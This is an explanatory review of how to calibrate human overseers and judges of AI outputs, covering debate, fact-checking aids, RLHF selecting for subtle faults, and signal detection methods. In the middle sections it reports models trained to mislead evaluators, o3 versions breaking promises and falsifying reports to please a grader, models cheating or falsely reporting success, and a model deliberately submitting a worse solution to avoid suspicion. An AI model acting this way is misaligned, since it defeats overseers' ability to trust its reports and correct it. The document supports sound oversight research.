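Participants in both groups were on average more confident in the AI's answer after their research than before, even when the answer was wrong. The same was true of those offered a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Many explained that they had found nothing against the AI's answer. One wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI".

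People who search for objections to an AI's answer and find none can reasonably become more confident in it. Suppose the AI is right 75% of the time, and 20 minutes of research turns up an objection to 10% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Someone who finds no objection should raise their confidence from 75% to 82%, and someone who finds one should lower it to 43%. So 60% of the people checking wrong answers will become more confident without making a reasoning error.

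But their average confidence should still fall. In this example, it would drop to 66% across the wrong answers, because the minority who find an objection become much less confident. Over many wrong answers, research should on average lower the confidence of anyone who correctly judges how strong their evidence is. The observed rise is therefore good evidence that participants gave too much weight to finding support for the AI, or too little to signs that it was wrong. However, the rise comes from only 12 wrong answers, some of which may have been wrong because the material online was misleading.

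Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias. Trust in the AI and lack of specialist knowledge probably contributed too, since one participant struggling with a legal question wrote that they "had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". People showed some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, because they moved less towards the AI's answer when it was wrong.

An extra group of ten people did the research without seeing any AI answer. They averaged 73%, about the same as the other participants, but the standard deviation of their scores was 12 percentage points, compared with 4 and 6 in the main groups. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen the AI's answers, and two others scored 50% and 58%. Luck alone would produce a standard deviation of roughly 5 or 6 points on 48 questions. The scores of people who had seen the AI's answers therefore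 varied no more than luck would explain, so overall accuracy could not have identified the better judges among them. Ten people are too few to be sure, but it seems that sharing one source of advice can hide differences between judges that an unaided test would reveal.

### Help for fact-checkers

Google DeepMind has studied how to give raters AI help without making them defer to it. Its report *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that raters who are "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always accept it, which would defeat the purpose of having them. In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk given before there were results, Bridgers (2024) described a sandwiching setup for fact-checking, in which ordinary raters were less accurate than an AI fact-checker and the AI was less accurate than trained human fact-checkers.

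*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which ordinary raters and an AI fact-checker judged whether 1,918 sentences from the chatbot Gemini were accurate. The researchers scored these judgments against the majority verdict of three trained fact-checkers. Raters were right 75.1% of the time and the AI 87.7%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the raters' majority verdict was right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. Using the raters' verdict for just those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the confidence cut-off on the same sentences they used to measure this gain, so the gain may be smaller on new sentences.

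They then tested nine forms of help on the difficult sentences, with about 70 raters each. They defined over-reliance as doing worse than unaided raters when the AI is wrong, and under-reliance as still getting the answer wrong when the AI is right.

| What raters saw | Accuracy when AI right | Accuracy when AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71% | 62% | 67% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79% | 64% | 73% |
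| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 70% |

The figure of about 45% follows from the other numbers in its row. Raters who saw the AI's full reasoning and verdict were about as accurate overall as those with no help, but made very different mistakes. They followed the AI whether it was right or wrong, despite several warnings that it could mislead them. Showing only the evidence was the only form of help that significantly improved accuracy when the AI was right without reducing it when the AI was wrong. Even then, raters misjudged about a fifth of the sentences that the AI had judged correctly.

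Raters who saw the AI's full reasoning and verdict still relied on the AI too much when the researchers offered a bonus for accuracy.

These effects didn't last when the researchers later retested the same pool of raters, who had become more practised, even though the task, sentences and AI were the same. Unaided accuracy on the difficult sentences had risen from 67% to 74%. Evidence no longer helped, and the full report with the AI's verdict and confidence reduced accuracy to 70%. Jain and colleagues conclude that help tested on one group of raters may not work for others, "or even the same raters at a later time". An organisation that calibrates overseers would have to retest them as they gain experience.

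### Debates on several kinds of task

Researchers usually compare debate between two AI systems with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge can question it. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), experiments have found that human and AI judges do better with debate than with consultancy when the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. When people played the consultants, many of the judges' errors happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

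Consultancy of this kind is easy to beat, since a judge who always sides with the consultant will be right only half the time. Real AI systems usually give the answer they rate most likely to be right. In "open consultancy", the AI chooses which side to argue, so a judge who always defers to it is right as often as the AI is. Recchia and colleagues, who used open consultancy in their own experiments, knew of no public test in which human judges did better with another method than with open consultancy from a leading model.

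Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested whether the results held across nine tasks, with AI models instead of people as judges. Debate beat ordinary consultancy on every kind of task, but its advantage over letting the judge answer alone varied. Most judges did better with debate when the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. On mathematics, logic and science questions, where nobody had extra information, debate helped a little or not at all, and on questions with images it made no significant difference. The weakest judge did better alone on the questions without an article.

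An experimenter who had tested only reading comprehension would have overestimated how much debate helps on other tasks. Debate probably helped there by giving the judge missing facts. Overseers may also need debate to help them follow reasoning that is too hard for them, and these results are much weaker evidence that it can.

The same experiments suggest that debate helps judges most when the AI is wrong. In open consultancy, the AI judges were accurate when the consultant chose the right answer and did badly when it chose the wrong one. An opposing debater made them much better at noticing a wrong choice and somewhat worse at recognising a right one. Recchia and colleagues found a similar improvement among people who read arguments for both sides. But when Jain and colleagues showed raters two opposing fact-checks, the raters did no better than unaided ones, whether the AI's preferred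 verdict was right or wrong. The two reports were long, and raters may have ignored them.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They recruited 507 people to judge claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the debaters. About half the participants began with a false general belief about the topic. In the main debate condition, accuracy rose from 41% before the debate to 58% after it. With a consultant instead of a debate, it went from 51% to 49%.

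The rise is statistically significant, but the debate group began below the 50% expected from guessing, perhaps by chance, so its accuracy would probably have risen somewhat anyway. The final accuracies of 58% and 49% are a fairer comparison of the two methods, but with roughly 90 and 80 people, that difference could easily be chance. In another group, which read the debates before discussing them with other people, accuracy rose from 52% to 63%, though this was not significant after correcting for the number of tests. The results suggest that debate helps human judges, but probably by less than 16 points.

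Carro and colleagues also tested whether the benefit carried over to related questions. After a debate about one aspect of a topic, some participants answered a question about another. For example, someone who had read about US policy on supersonic aircraft might answer a question about an accident involving one. Accuracy was 58%, about the same as for people tested on the claim they had seen debated. The researchers take this as a sign that the benefit carries over, but 58% was not significantly better than guessing, and the difference between the two conditions could plausibly be anywhere from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other.

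AI judges responded less consistently to the same debates. When not instructed to hold a particular belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79% and a small open model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72% to 48%. Researchers often use AI judges because they are cheap, but these results suggest that a method that helps one judge may not help another.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes an earlier study by Engels and colleagues of four oversight games between AI systems. Debate had the highest success rate at a fixed gap in ability, but all four games succeeded less often as the overseen system became stronger.

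### Average gains and individual biases

These experiments mostly measure whether a method helps judges on average, not whether an individual judge's measured bias carries over to other tasks. The answers to these two questions can differ. Suppose four judges have the following false-approval rates, and debate lowers every rate by 10 percentage points in both subjects.

| Judge | Law, alone | Law, with debate | Surgery, alone | Surgery, with debate |
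|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| B | 30% | 20% | 50% | 40% |
| C | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| D | 50% | 40% | 40% | 30% |
| Average | 35% | 25% | 35% | 25% |

Debate helps judges as much in surgery as in law, but a judge's score in law does not predict their score in surgery. An organisation that chose A and B for their top scores in law would get an average false-approval rate of 30% in surgery with debate, worse than the 25% expected from a random choice.

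Kenton and colleagues tested four AI judges and found that their ranking was roughly the same on every kind of task, although the benefit of debate varied. But the judges also tended to favour answers in a particular position, often more strongly in debates than when answering alone, so a test without debate would often have underestimated this bias.

None of these studies reports whether a human judge's bias on one task predicts the same person's bias on another, and most could not have tested this.

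| Study | What each judge did | Could it test whether a person's bias carries over? |
|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues | One of two tasks | No, different people did each task |
| Recchia and colleagues, first experiment | Four subjects, one question each | No, too few questions |
| Recchia and colleagues, second experiment | Four subjects, 12 questions each | Yes, but only roughly |
| Jain and colleagues | Fact-checking only | No, only one task |
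| Kenton and colleagues | Up to nine tasks | No, the judges were AI models |
| Carro and colleagues | At most one debate | No, only one judgment after it |

The closest thing to such a test is the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, who also gave participants reasoning tests. Accuracy in judging the AI's answers correlated with numeracy (0.25) and skill at logical deductions (0.15), but not significantly with two other tests. With only four questions per person, luck would have hidden much of any stronger relationship. But these correlations concern general ability, and a numerate person may still approve faulty answers too readily.

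The second experiment could give a more direct answer, because 106 people judged the same questions in four subjects and the researchers published their data. Anyone could check whether the people who accepted the most wrong answers about contract law also accepted the most about surgery.

The result would be noisy, because each person saw only three wrong AI answers per subject. Suppose each person's true false-approval rate is the same in every subject, and these rates average 65% across people, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Chance would still reduce the expected correlation between two subjects from 1 to about 0.25. If the true correlation were 0.5, the expected observed correlation would be about 0.12, which a study of 106 people would usually fail to distinguish from zero. Combining all six pairs of subjects would help somewhat, but showing each person more wrong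 answers would help much more. With 30 per subject, a true correlation of 1 would appear as about 0.77.

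## AI systems trained against the overseer's judgment

Most of these experiments used models that had not been trained on the judges' verdicts. Similarly, a radiologist's verdict on one scan doesn't make the next tumour harder to see. But AI developers use overseers' verdicts to change the system that produces the outputs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings. The first model then learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. This training discourages faults that people notice, because those lower the ratings, but not faults that people miss.

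### How training changes the remaining faults

Suppose an overseer catches 95% of visible faults and 30% of subtle ones, and 80% of a model's faults are visible. Out of 1,000 faults, the overseer catches 760 visible and 60 subtle ones, or 82% in total. Training then removes exactly the faults the overseer caught. Of the 180 that remain, 40 are visible and 140 are subtle, so the same overseer catches only 44% of them. After another round of training, the overseer catches 31% of the remaining faults.

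| | Visible faults | Subtle faults | Share the overseer catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 800 | 200 | 82% |
| After one round | 40 | 140 | 44% |
| After two rounds | 2 | 98 | 31% |

The overseer has not changed, but the calibration is out of date. The false-approval rate has gone from 18% to 56% and then 69%.

An organisation that kept using the old false-approval rate of 18% would greatly overestimate the quality of the outputs. Suppose the overseer approves 90% of good outputs, and a fifth of all outputs are faulty after the first round. The overseer will approve 83% of all outputs. With the old rate, the correction formula estimates that 90% of outputs are good and about 2% of the approved ones are faulty. In fact, 80% of outputs are good and 13% of the approved ones are faulty.

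Training still helps in this example, because the number of faults that the overseer misses falls from 180 to 100 and then 69. Training would do harm if the model learned to hide its faults instead of avoiding them. If the model still produced 1,000 faults after the first round, in the new mixture, the overseer would miss about 556 of them, about three times the original 180.

Training an AI system can even change which overseer catches more faults. Suppose a second overseer catches 90% of visible faults and 45% of subtle ones. Before the system is trained, they catch 81% of all faults, slightly fewer than the first overseer. After a round of training the system on the first overseer's verdicts, the second catches 55% and the first 44%. An organisation could avoid choosing the wrong person by recording a separate catch rate for each kind of fault, much as crowd workers need a separate score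 for each category.

Separate rates are enough only if the faults within each kind are equally hard to catch. An overseer who catches 30% of subtle faults could be catching 60% of one half and none of the other. The overall catch rate would then start at the same 82% but fall to 34% after one round and 10% after two, because the faults the overseer can't see would make up a growing share of those that remain. The original test would give the same result whether the 30% was uniform or split this way, unless the organiser already knew how to divide the subtle faults.

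The shift towards subtle faults follows the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection:

change in a trait's average = covariance of the trait with fitness / average fitness

Here the trait is subtlety, and a fault's fitness is its chance of escaping notice. That chance is 5% for visible faults, 70% for subtle ones and 18% on average. The covariance between subtlety and fitness is 0.104, so the share of faults that are subtle rises by 0.104 / 0.18, or 58 percentage points, from 20% to 78%.

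*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the same equation to reinforcement learning. In a simulation, the reward depended only on the quality of an action. A second, unrewarded trait still became more common when it was positively correlated with quality and less common when it was negatively correlated, and the equation tracked these changes closely. Training on approval could therefore also spread features that nobody chose to reward, such as a confident tone, if approved outputs tend to have them.

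### Evaluators before and after training

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect on tasks with known answers. One small language model answered questions about passages averaging about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and another wrote programs. For each task, people judged the model's outputs on 250 questions, from before and after training, without knowing which version had produced them.

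The 35 evaluators for the reading task, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right. The ten evaluators for the programming task were students with Python experience. They had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it and write their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts.

Nobody judged outputs during training, so the reward was a stand-in for human approval. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on human judgments about the same kind of question and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, the model received the reward if its program passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests. The correlation between this reward and evaluators' verdicts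 was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between different people's verdicts (0.63).

| Task and reward | False-approval rate, before → after | Share of all verdicts that were wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments on the same task | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

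Human approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the models' accuracy barely improved. In the first row, evaluators were wrong more often than chance. The false-approval rates cover only questions that both the original and the trained model got wrong, so the rise can't come from the trained model failing on harder questions. An organisation that had calibrated these evaluators on the original model's answers would have greatly underestimated how often they approved the trained model's mistakes.

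Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so lack of effort doesn't explain the result. They also became more confident in their mistakes. On the reading task, for example, they marked more wrong answers as certainly right. This makes confidence less useful for deciding which verdicts need a second reader.

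The trained models had become better at passing the checks that people use. The original model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves, while the trained model's were consistent and used invented evidence that was more convincing. Wrong programs from the original model typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but some from the trained model passed all three to five of the evaluator's tests. In one case, the evaluator was fooled by the trained model's program but not by the original's, even though the trained model's passed only 27% of the full set of tests and the original's passed 58%. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that evaluators looked for first.

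Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the task and reward, made more errors after the model was trained. These figures don't show whether the people who were best at judging the original model were also best at judging the trained one.

When Wen and colleagues instead trained models on actual correctness, the models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself.

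The exact numbers are weak evidence about current systems, because the models had only about 7 billion parameters and people had only three minutes to check an answer against a long passage. But one group supplied the judgments for the reading rewards and a different group later judged the answers, so what the model learned from the first group's weaknesses also worked on the second. An organisation therefore can't assume that an overseer is safe from this effect because their own verdicts weren't used in training.

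Wen and colleagues also tested a method for detecting faults from a model's internal activity. It scored 99.3%, where 50% is chance, on faults that researchers had deliberately trained into a different model, but it did little better than chance on faults that arose through ordinary training. Known-answer tasks for overseers could fail in the same way if the organiser makes them by planting errors in good outputs, because an overseer who catches every planted error may still miss the errors that training has selected.

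### Models that track what the grader rewards

Wen and colleagues measured how a model's training affected people. Other researchers have looked for reward-seeking, a change in the model itself that makes its behaviour depend on what it has learned about its grader. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that aims for the grader's approval and one that does what its developers intended will behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

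*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's behaviour depended more on its grader's preferences or its users'. The study trained two copies of the model on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that preferred one of two equivalent ways of writing code and users who preferred the other. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If each copy then wrote code in the style its documents attributed to the grader, the grader's preferences had more influence than the users'. The grader was an automated scorer, not a person.

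Researchers applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of reinforcement learning, none of which had received safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. When those three conflicted with each other, the models' choices changed much less between versions. The increase in siding with the grader was clear on two of the four main tests, but the evidence was mixed on the other two.

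The researchers then put honesty in conflict with finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although it could not complete its assignment without that tool.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise after learning that the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke its promise after learning that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
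| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In both cases, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference. The late version also responded much more strongly than the early one on a second test, which involved falsifying a report.

This is fairly strong evidence that the o3 versions became more sensitive to the grader, but it doesn't show that all reinforcement learning has this effect. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, by the LessWrong user vigji (2026), tried the method on the open model Olmo 3 and did not reproduce the result, although this was only a course project. Results also varied among models that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tests. The average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model, but only from 2 to 15 in another.

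Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) offers a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make such traits more common. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, suggests that varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, because thinking about the reward can work in many settings where a narrower habit would fail.

Reward-seeking matters for calibration because it may make a model's outputs on known-answer tasks different from its outputs on the target task. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives the example of a model that could cheat on a coding task by hard-coding the expected results, but refrains because a grader would probably notice. Such a model might behave well wherever it detects signs of a careful check and badly elsewhere. If known-answer tasks carry those signs, overseers will see few of the faults that appear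 in unchecked work. Crowd workers sometimes recognise the gold questions used to test them, but here the model producing the work, rather than the overseer judging it, would recognise the test.

Some models have already reasoned about how their work will be judged. Højmark and colleagues cite a case in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos obtained the right answers to a task and deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". In their own tests for reward-seeking, they also observed models recognising that they were being tested and choosing the users' preference for that reason. More training may not remove the problem, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader wants will earn the full reward, leaving training nothing to correct.

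### Four arguments from automated safety research

Human overseers may soon have to judge research on whether the next AI system is safe. Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which AI agents do more and more of this research, and people use the results to estimate the chance that the next model is secretly pursuing its own goals. They argue that the estimate could be badly wrong even if no agent tries to sabotage the work.

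Models already misreport their work on hard tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. People can catch many such errors today, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect errors that are harder to catch.

**Selection for undetected mistakes.** The worked example shows this effect, which makes a calibration go out of date sooner. If the organisation has an independent source of right answers, a new test would reveal that the overseer's catch rate has fallen from 82% to 44%. The danger is greater when the experts who write the answer key miss the same kinds of faults as the overseer. Suppose the overseer catches 80 of the 180 faults left after one round, and the experts overlook half of the other 100. Those 50 faulty outputs are marked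 as good in the key. The measured false-approval rate is then 50 out of 130, or 38%, while the true rate is 100 out of 180, or 56%.

AI agents can make mistakes that human researchers would be unlikely to make. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the purpose of a safety test to the model taking it, and a reviewer might not think to look for this. Known-answer tasks based on typical human errors would not measure how well overseers catch such mistakes. Tasks based on the agent's own outputs could, if somebody has noticed the mistakes and recorded them in the answer key. People can often learn to spot a strange mistake once they know about it, so these mistakes limit how long a calibration stays valid but don't rule out calibration.

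Research on very capable systems may use unfamiliar concepts, or patterns that an AI has found in huge amounts of data. If no expert can follow an argument, experts can't write an answer key by checking it. Sometimes people can still check the conclusion, for instance by waiting for the result of an experiment that the AI predicted. An organisation could then measure how often overseers approve false conclusions. But overseers who can't follow the reasoning have to rely on cues such as clarity and apparent care, and training can easily produce those cues in faulty work. If people can't check the conclusion independently either, they can't calibrate overseers on this kind of research.

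**Correlated outputs.** Agents with the same weights and training data tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose an overseer correctly judges that each of ten papers has a 10% chance of being wrong, and that a safety claim fails only if all ten are. If the errors are independent, the chance of this is one in ten billion. If the papers share an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and all ten are wrong when it is, the chance is at least 5%. The overseer judges each paper accurately in both cases, so calibration on individual outputs is a poor guide to the combined verdict when errors are correlated.

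Correlated faults also make the known-answer test less informative, as related seed questions do in tests of experts. Suppose a test contains 100 faulty outputs, ten from each of ten bad habits of the model. If an overseer's verdicts on faults from the same habit correlate at 0.5, the 100 outputs provide about as much information as 18 independent ones. For a false-approval rate of 20%, the margin of error would grow from 8 percentage points to about 18.

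One objection to the whole argument is that people will learn to distrust AI-written research. They may not know which papers are faulty, but if they know that many are, they can give each one less weight. The main harm would then be slower progress, because thousands of papers would provide only as much evidence as a few good ones.

This is a reasonable objection, and a suitable discount would prevent overconfidence even if overseers could never find the individual faults. But choosing the discount requires an up-to-date estimate of how often approved work is wrong. In the example where the true figure is 13%, people who based their discount on the old estimate of 2% would still trust the work too much. Research agents could also produce so much work that reviewers have to hurry, which would raise the false-approval rate further.

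### Keeping a calibration current

The most direct remedy is to take known-answer items from the current model's outputs, so that the test includes the model's present mix of faults and any strange mistakes that the answer key records. Bowkis and colleagues suggest two sources of research tasks with known answers: problems that are easy for specialists to judge but hard for other people, and completed research too recent to be in the model's training data.

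Calibration works only if the model makes similar faults on the known-answer tasks and the target task, and training can make those faults differ. Where right answers exist, developers can reward the model for correctness, but on the target task they may have only human approval. Wen and colleagues' models misled people far less when trained on correctness, so testing overseers on outputs from a task with a correctness reward would probably overstate how well they judge the target task. To avoid this, an organisation could set aside some checkable tasks and train the model on them with approval alone. The overseers would then face faults that had survived a similar kind of selection, although the subject and difficulty might still differ.

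An organisation can also recalibrate overseers after each round of training. In the worked example, this would show that the false-approval rate had risen from 18% to 56%, and the organisation could correct its estimates or give the overseer more help. Like drawing items from the current model, recalibration doesn't help if the test tasks are unrepresentative. It also takes more work as the model improves. After two rounds in the example, the model makes a tenth as many faults, so the organisation would have to check ten times as many outputs to find 100 faulty ones.

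Another precaution is to keep verdicts on known-answer tasks out of the reward. If those verdicts enter training, the model may learn to avoid the faults overseers notice on exactly the kinds of task in the test, and the overseer's score will then no longer reflect how well they judge other tasks. Keeping the verdicts out can't make the test resemble the target task more than it already does, and the model can still learn from verdicts on other work. Even a separate group of overseers whose verdicts never enter training would have only limited protection, because Wen and colleagues' reading evaluators were such a group.

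AI critics, which point out faults to the overseer, can help directly with unchecked work. Suppose a critic raises the overseer's catch rate on subtle faults from 30% to 60%. After one round of training on unaided verdicts, the overseer would then catch 68% of the remaining faults instead of 44%. But if the aided verdicts also serve as the reward, training selects for faults that escape both the person and the critic. Starting from the original mixture, the aided overseer's catch rate would stay higher than the unaided overseer's but still fall, from 88% before training to 72% after one round and 62% after two.

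A critic could be useful even when no known-answer task resembles the target, but the organisation couldn't measure how much it helped. A critic built from the same model it reviews may also share that model's blind spots. Bowkis and colleagues expect better judges and interfaces to be insufficient because human judgment is limited, and they think existing methods of breaking a problem into easier parts handle correlated evidence poorly. Wen and colleagues reviewed forms of AI help for evaluators in 2024 and found that researchers had tested most of them on outputs without the subtle, misleading errors that tend to remain after training on approval.

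## How to calibrate overseers and test whether the result carries over

An organisation that retests its overseers after each round of training needs a test it can repeat and a way to find out how far to trust the scores. Suppose a company has twelve reviewers who approve or reject research reports written by an AI system. Each reviewer spends about four hours on a report and reads 40 a month. Nobody has checked most of the conclusions, and some may be impossible to check. The company wants to know how many faulty reports its reviewers approve.

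### Building the test

The company first needs reports whose conclusions it can check but its reviewers can't. It could ask the AI system to investigate questions the company has already settled with unpublished experiments, withhold the results, and mark each report against the experimental result. The reports should come from the current model and match the unchecked ones in subject, deadline and the other respects in which known-answer tasks tend to differ from target tasks. Difficulty is hard to match, but including many questions whose results surprised the company's specialists would narrow the gap.

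Natural faults accumulate slowly. If one report in ten is faulty, the company has to check 500 reports to find 50 faulty ones. To get more examples, it can plant faults in sound reports by leaving out failed runs or claiming more than the data support, then rewriting the rest to fit. It records the kind of each fault. If reviewers catch 80% of planted faults but only 50% of natural faults of the same kind, the company can still use planted faults to help compare reviewers, but not to estimate how many faults they miss in ordinary work.

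The answer key needs checking too. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), a study of AI judges, tested whether the judges could tell known right answers from known wrong ones before using those answers to fix the two ends of a rating scale. Without seeing the correct answer, the judges gave right answers an average of 3.91 out of five and wrong ones 2.32. The company could similarly ask specialists who know each result to confirm that the planted fault undermines the conclusion. It shouldn't drop a report just because the specialists find it hard, since that would make the test too easy.

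The test reports then go into the normal queue, with the same format and deadline as the others. Reviewers know that tests exist but not which reports are tests, and nobody sees the same one twice. The company has to withdraw each test report after the verdict so that nobody acts on a false result. If 10% of real reports are faulty, and one report in ten is a test with half the tests faulty, the overall share of faulty reports rises only to 14%. Keeping the share close to normal matters because people miss more faults when faults are rare. AISI's research agenda includes finding ways to measure and reduce this problem in people who audit AI systems.

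At that rate, a reviewer sees two faulty test reports a month and needs more than two years to see 50. The company will probably have replaced the AI system by then. The whole team sees 24 a month, so hidden tests can measure the team within a few months, but scoring individuals requires separate sessions in which reviewers know they are being tested. The company can compare the team's average in those sessions with its average on hidden tests to see how much the setting matters.

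### Error rates by kind of fault

A reviewer who approves 10 of 50 faulty reports has a measured false-approval rate of 20%. The approximate 95% range is

f ± 1.96 · √(f(1 − f) / n)

where f is the measured rate and n is the number of faulty reports. Here it runs from roughly 9% to 31%. With 200 faulty reports, it would run from 14% to 26%. Even a perfect score leaves some doubt, because a reviewer who catches all 50 could still have a true false-approval rate of about 6%.

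The ranges are wider for each kind of fault.

| Kind of fault | Faulty reports in test | Approved | False-approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation error | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| Overstated conclusion | 15 | 2 | 13% |
| Flawed experimental design | 15 | 7 | 47% |
| All | 50 | 10 | 20% |

The total of 20% depends on the mixture the company chose. If 70% of the AI system's natural faults are flawed designs and the other two kinds make up 15% each, the reviewer will approve about 35% of faulty reports. But the 47% comes from only 15 reports, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 21% to 73%. The company can get a much better estimate for each kind by combining the results of all twelve reviewers, provided they read different reports. If they all read the same 15, one unusually subtle fault could mislead all of them.

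### Sensitivity and the line for rejection

A false-approval rate depends on how well a reviewer can tell faulty reports from sound ones, and on how much evidence of a fault the reviewer wants before rejecting. Signal detection theory separates the two. It calls the first sensitivity, written d′, and the second the criterion, written c. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies it to people checking AI-assisted work, with these formulas:

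d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ · [z(H) + z(FA)]

H is the share of faulty items that the person rejects, and FA is the share of sound items that the person rejects. The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 10% becomes −1.28.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty reports rejected | 80% | 90% |
| Sound reports rejected | 10% | 20% |
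| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.22 | −0.22 |

B approves half as many faulty reports as A, but only because B rejects more readily. If half the test reports are faulty, both reviewers will get 85% of their verdicts right. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that studies of AI assistance usually report accuracy and agreement with the AI, measures that can hide a difference like this. The company could address A's leniency by asking A to be stricter, but a reviewer with low sensitivity needs training or better tools.

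*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) uses the same theory to study how an AI overseer reacts when a recommendation comes with a long record of apparently careful steps. The record might make errors harder to see, which would lower d′, or make the overseer more doubtful, which would shift c.

The formulas fail when a reviewer catches every fault of a given kind, because z(100%) is infinite. The usual fix is to add 0.5 to the number of catches and 1 to the number of faults, so that 10 out of 10 becomes 10.5 out of 11, or 95%.

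The best criterion depends on how common faults are and how much each mistake costs. A reviewer should reject a report when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a faulty report as from a sound one, where

β = (share sound / share faulty) × (stakes on a sound report / stakes on a faulty report)

The stakes are the value of a correct verdict plus the harm from a wrong one. Suppose they are ten times as high for a faulty report as for a sound one. If one report in ten is faulty, β is 0.9, and an ideal reviewer with a d′ of 2.12 misses about 13% of faults. If one in a hundred is faulty, β is 9.9, and the same reviewer misses about 51%. So the false-approval rate can rise sharply when faults become rare, even if the reviewer is unbiased and just as attentive. The best criterion also depends on the AI system's ability. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models people who accept or reject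 an AI's advice and finds that a tendency to accept helps when the AI is more accurate than the person and can hurt when the person is more accurate.

If sensitivity stayed the same on unchecked work and only the criterion changed, the company could sometimes calculate the new false-approval rate. When nearly all reports are sound, the share that a reviewer rejects is almost equal to FA, and H can be calculated from FA and d′. The hospital experiment with secretly added mammograms suggests that this calculation would help only partly. The radiologists' d′ in the laboratory and the share of healthy women they recalled in the clinic predict that they would miss 17% of cancers there, but they missed 30%.

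*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats monitoring AI systems more generally as signal detection, and notes that people can miss relevant cues because of poor attention, motivation or training. All three can differ between a test and ordinary work, so a person's d′ is not fixed either.

### Holding out a domain

The most direct way to find out whether scores carry over is to treat a checkable domain as if it were the target.

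1. The company collects known-answer reports in several domains, such as computer security, training methods, statistics and biology.
2. It sets one domain aside and scores every reviewer on the others.
3. It uses those scores to predict each reviewer's false-approval rate in the domain it set aside, and records the predictions.
4. It tests the reviewers in that domain and compares the results with the predictions. It also checks whether it would have done better by predicting the team's average for everybody.
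5. It repeats the process with each of the other domains held out.

Here are invented results for six reviewers, with biology held out.

| Reviewer | False-approval rate in the other three domains | False-approval rate in biology |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 30% |
| B | 20% | 25% |
| C | 20% | 40% |
| D | 30% | 35% |
| E | 30% | 45% |
| F | 40% | 35% |
| Average | 25% | 35% |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.40, so the scores carry some information about who will do better. But using each reviewer's own score as the prediction gives an average error of 11.7 percentage points, compared with 10 points for predicting 25% for everyone. The individual scores did worse because they exaggerated the differences between reviewers. Neither method accounted for biology being harder for almost everyone.

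The check therefore gives two results, which the company should keep separate. The correlation shows how much to trust differences between reviewers. The gap between the averages shows how much a whole team's error rate can change from one domain to another, which matters more for estimating how many faulty reports get through.

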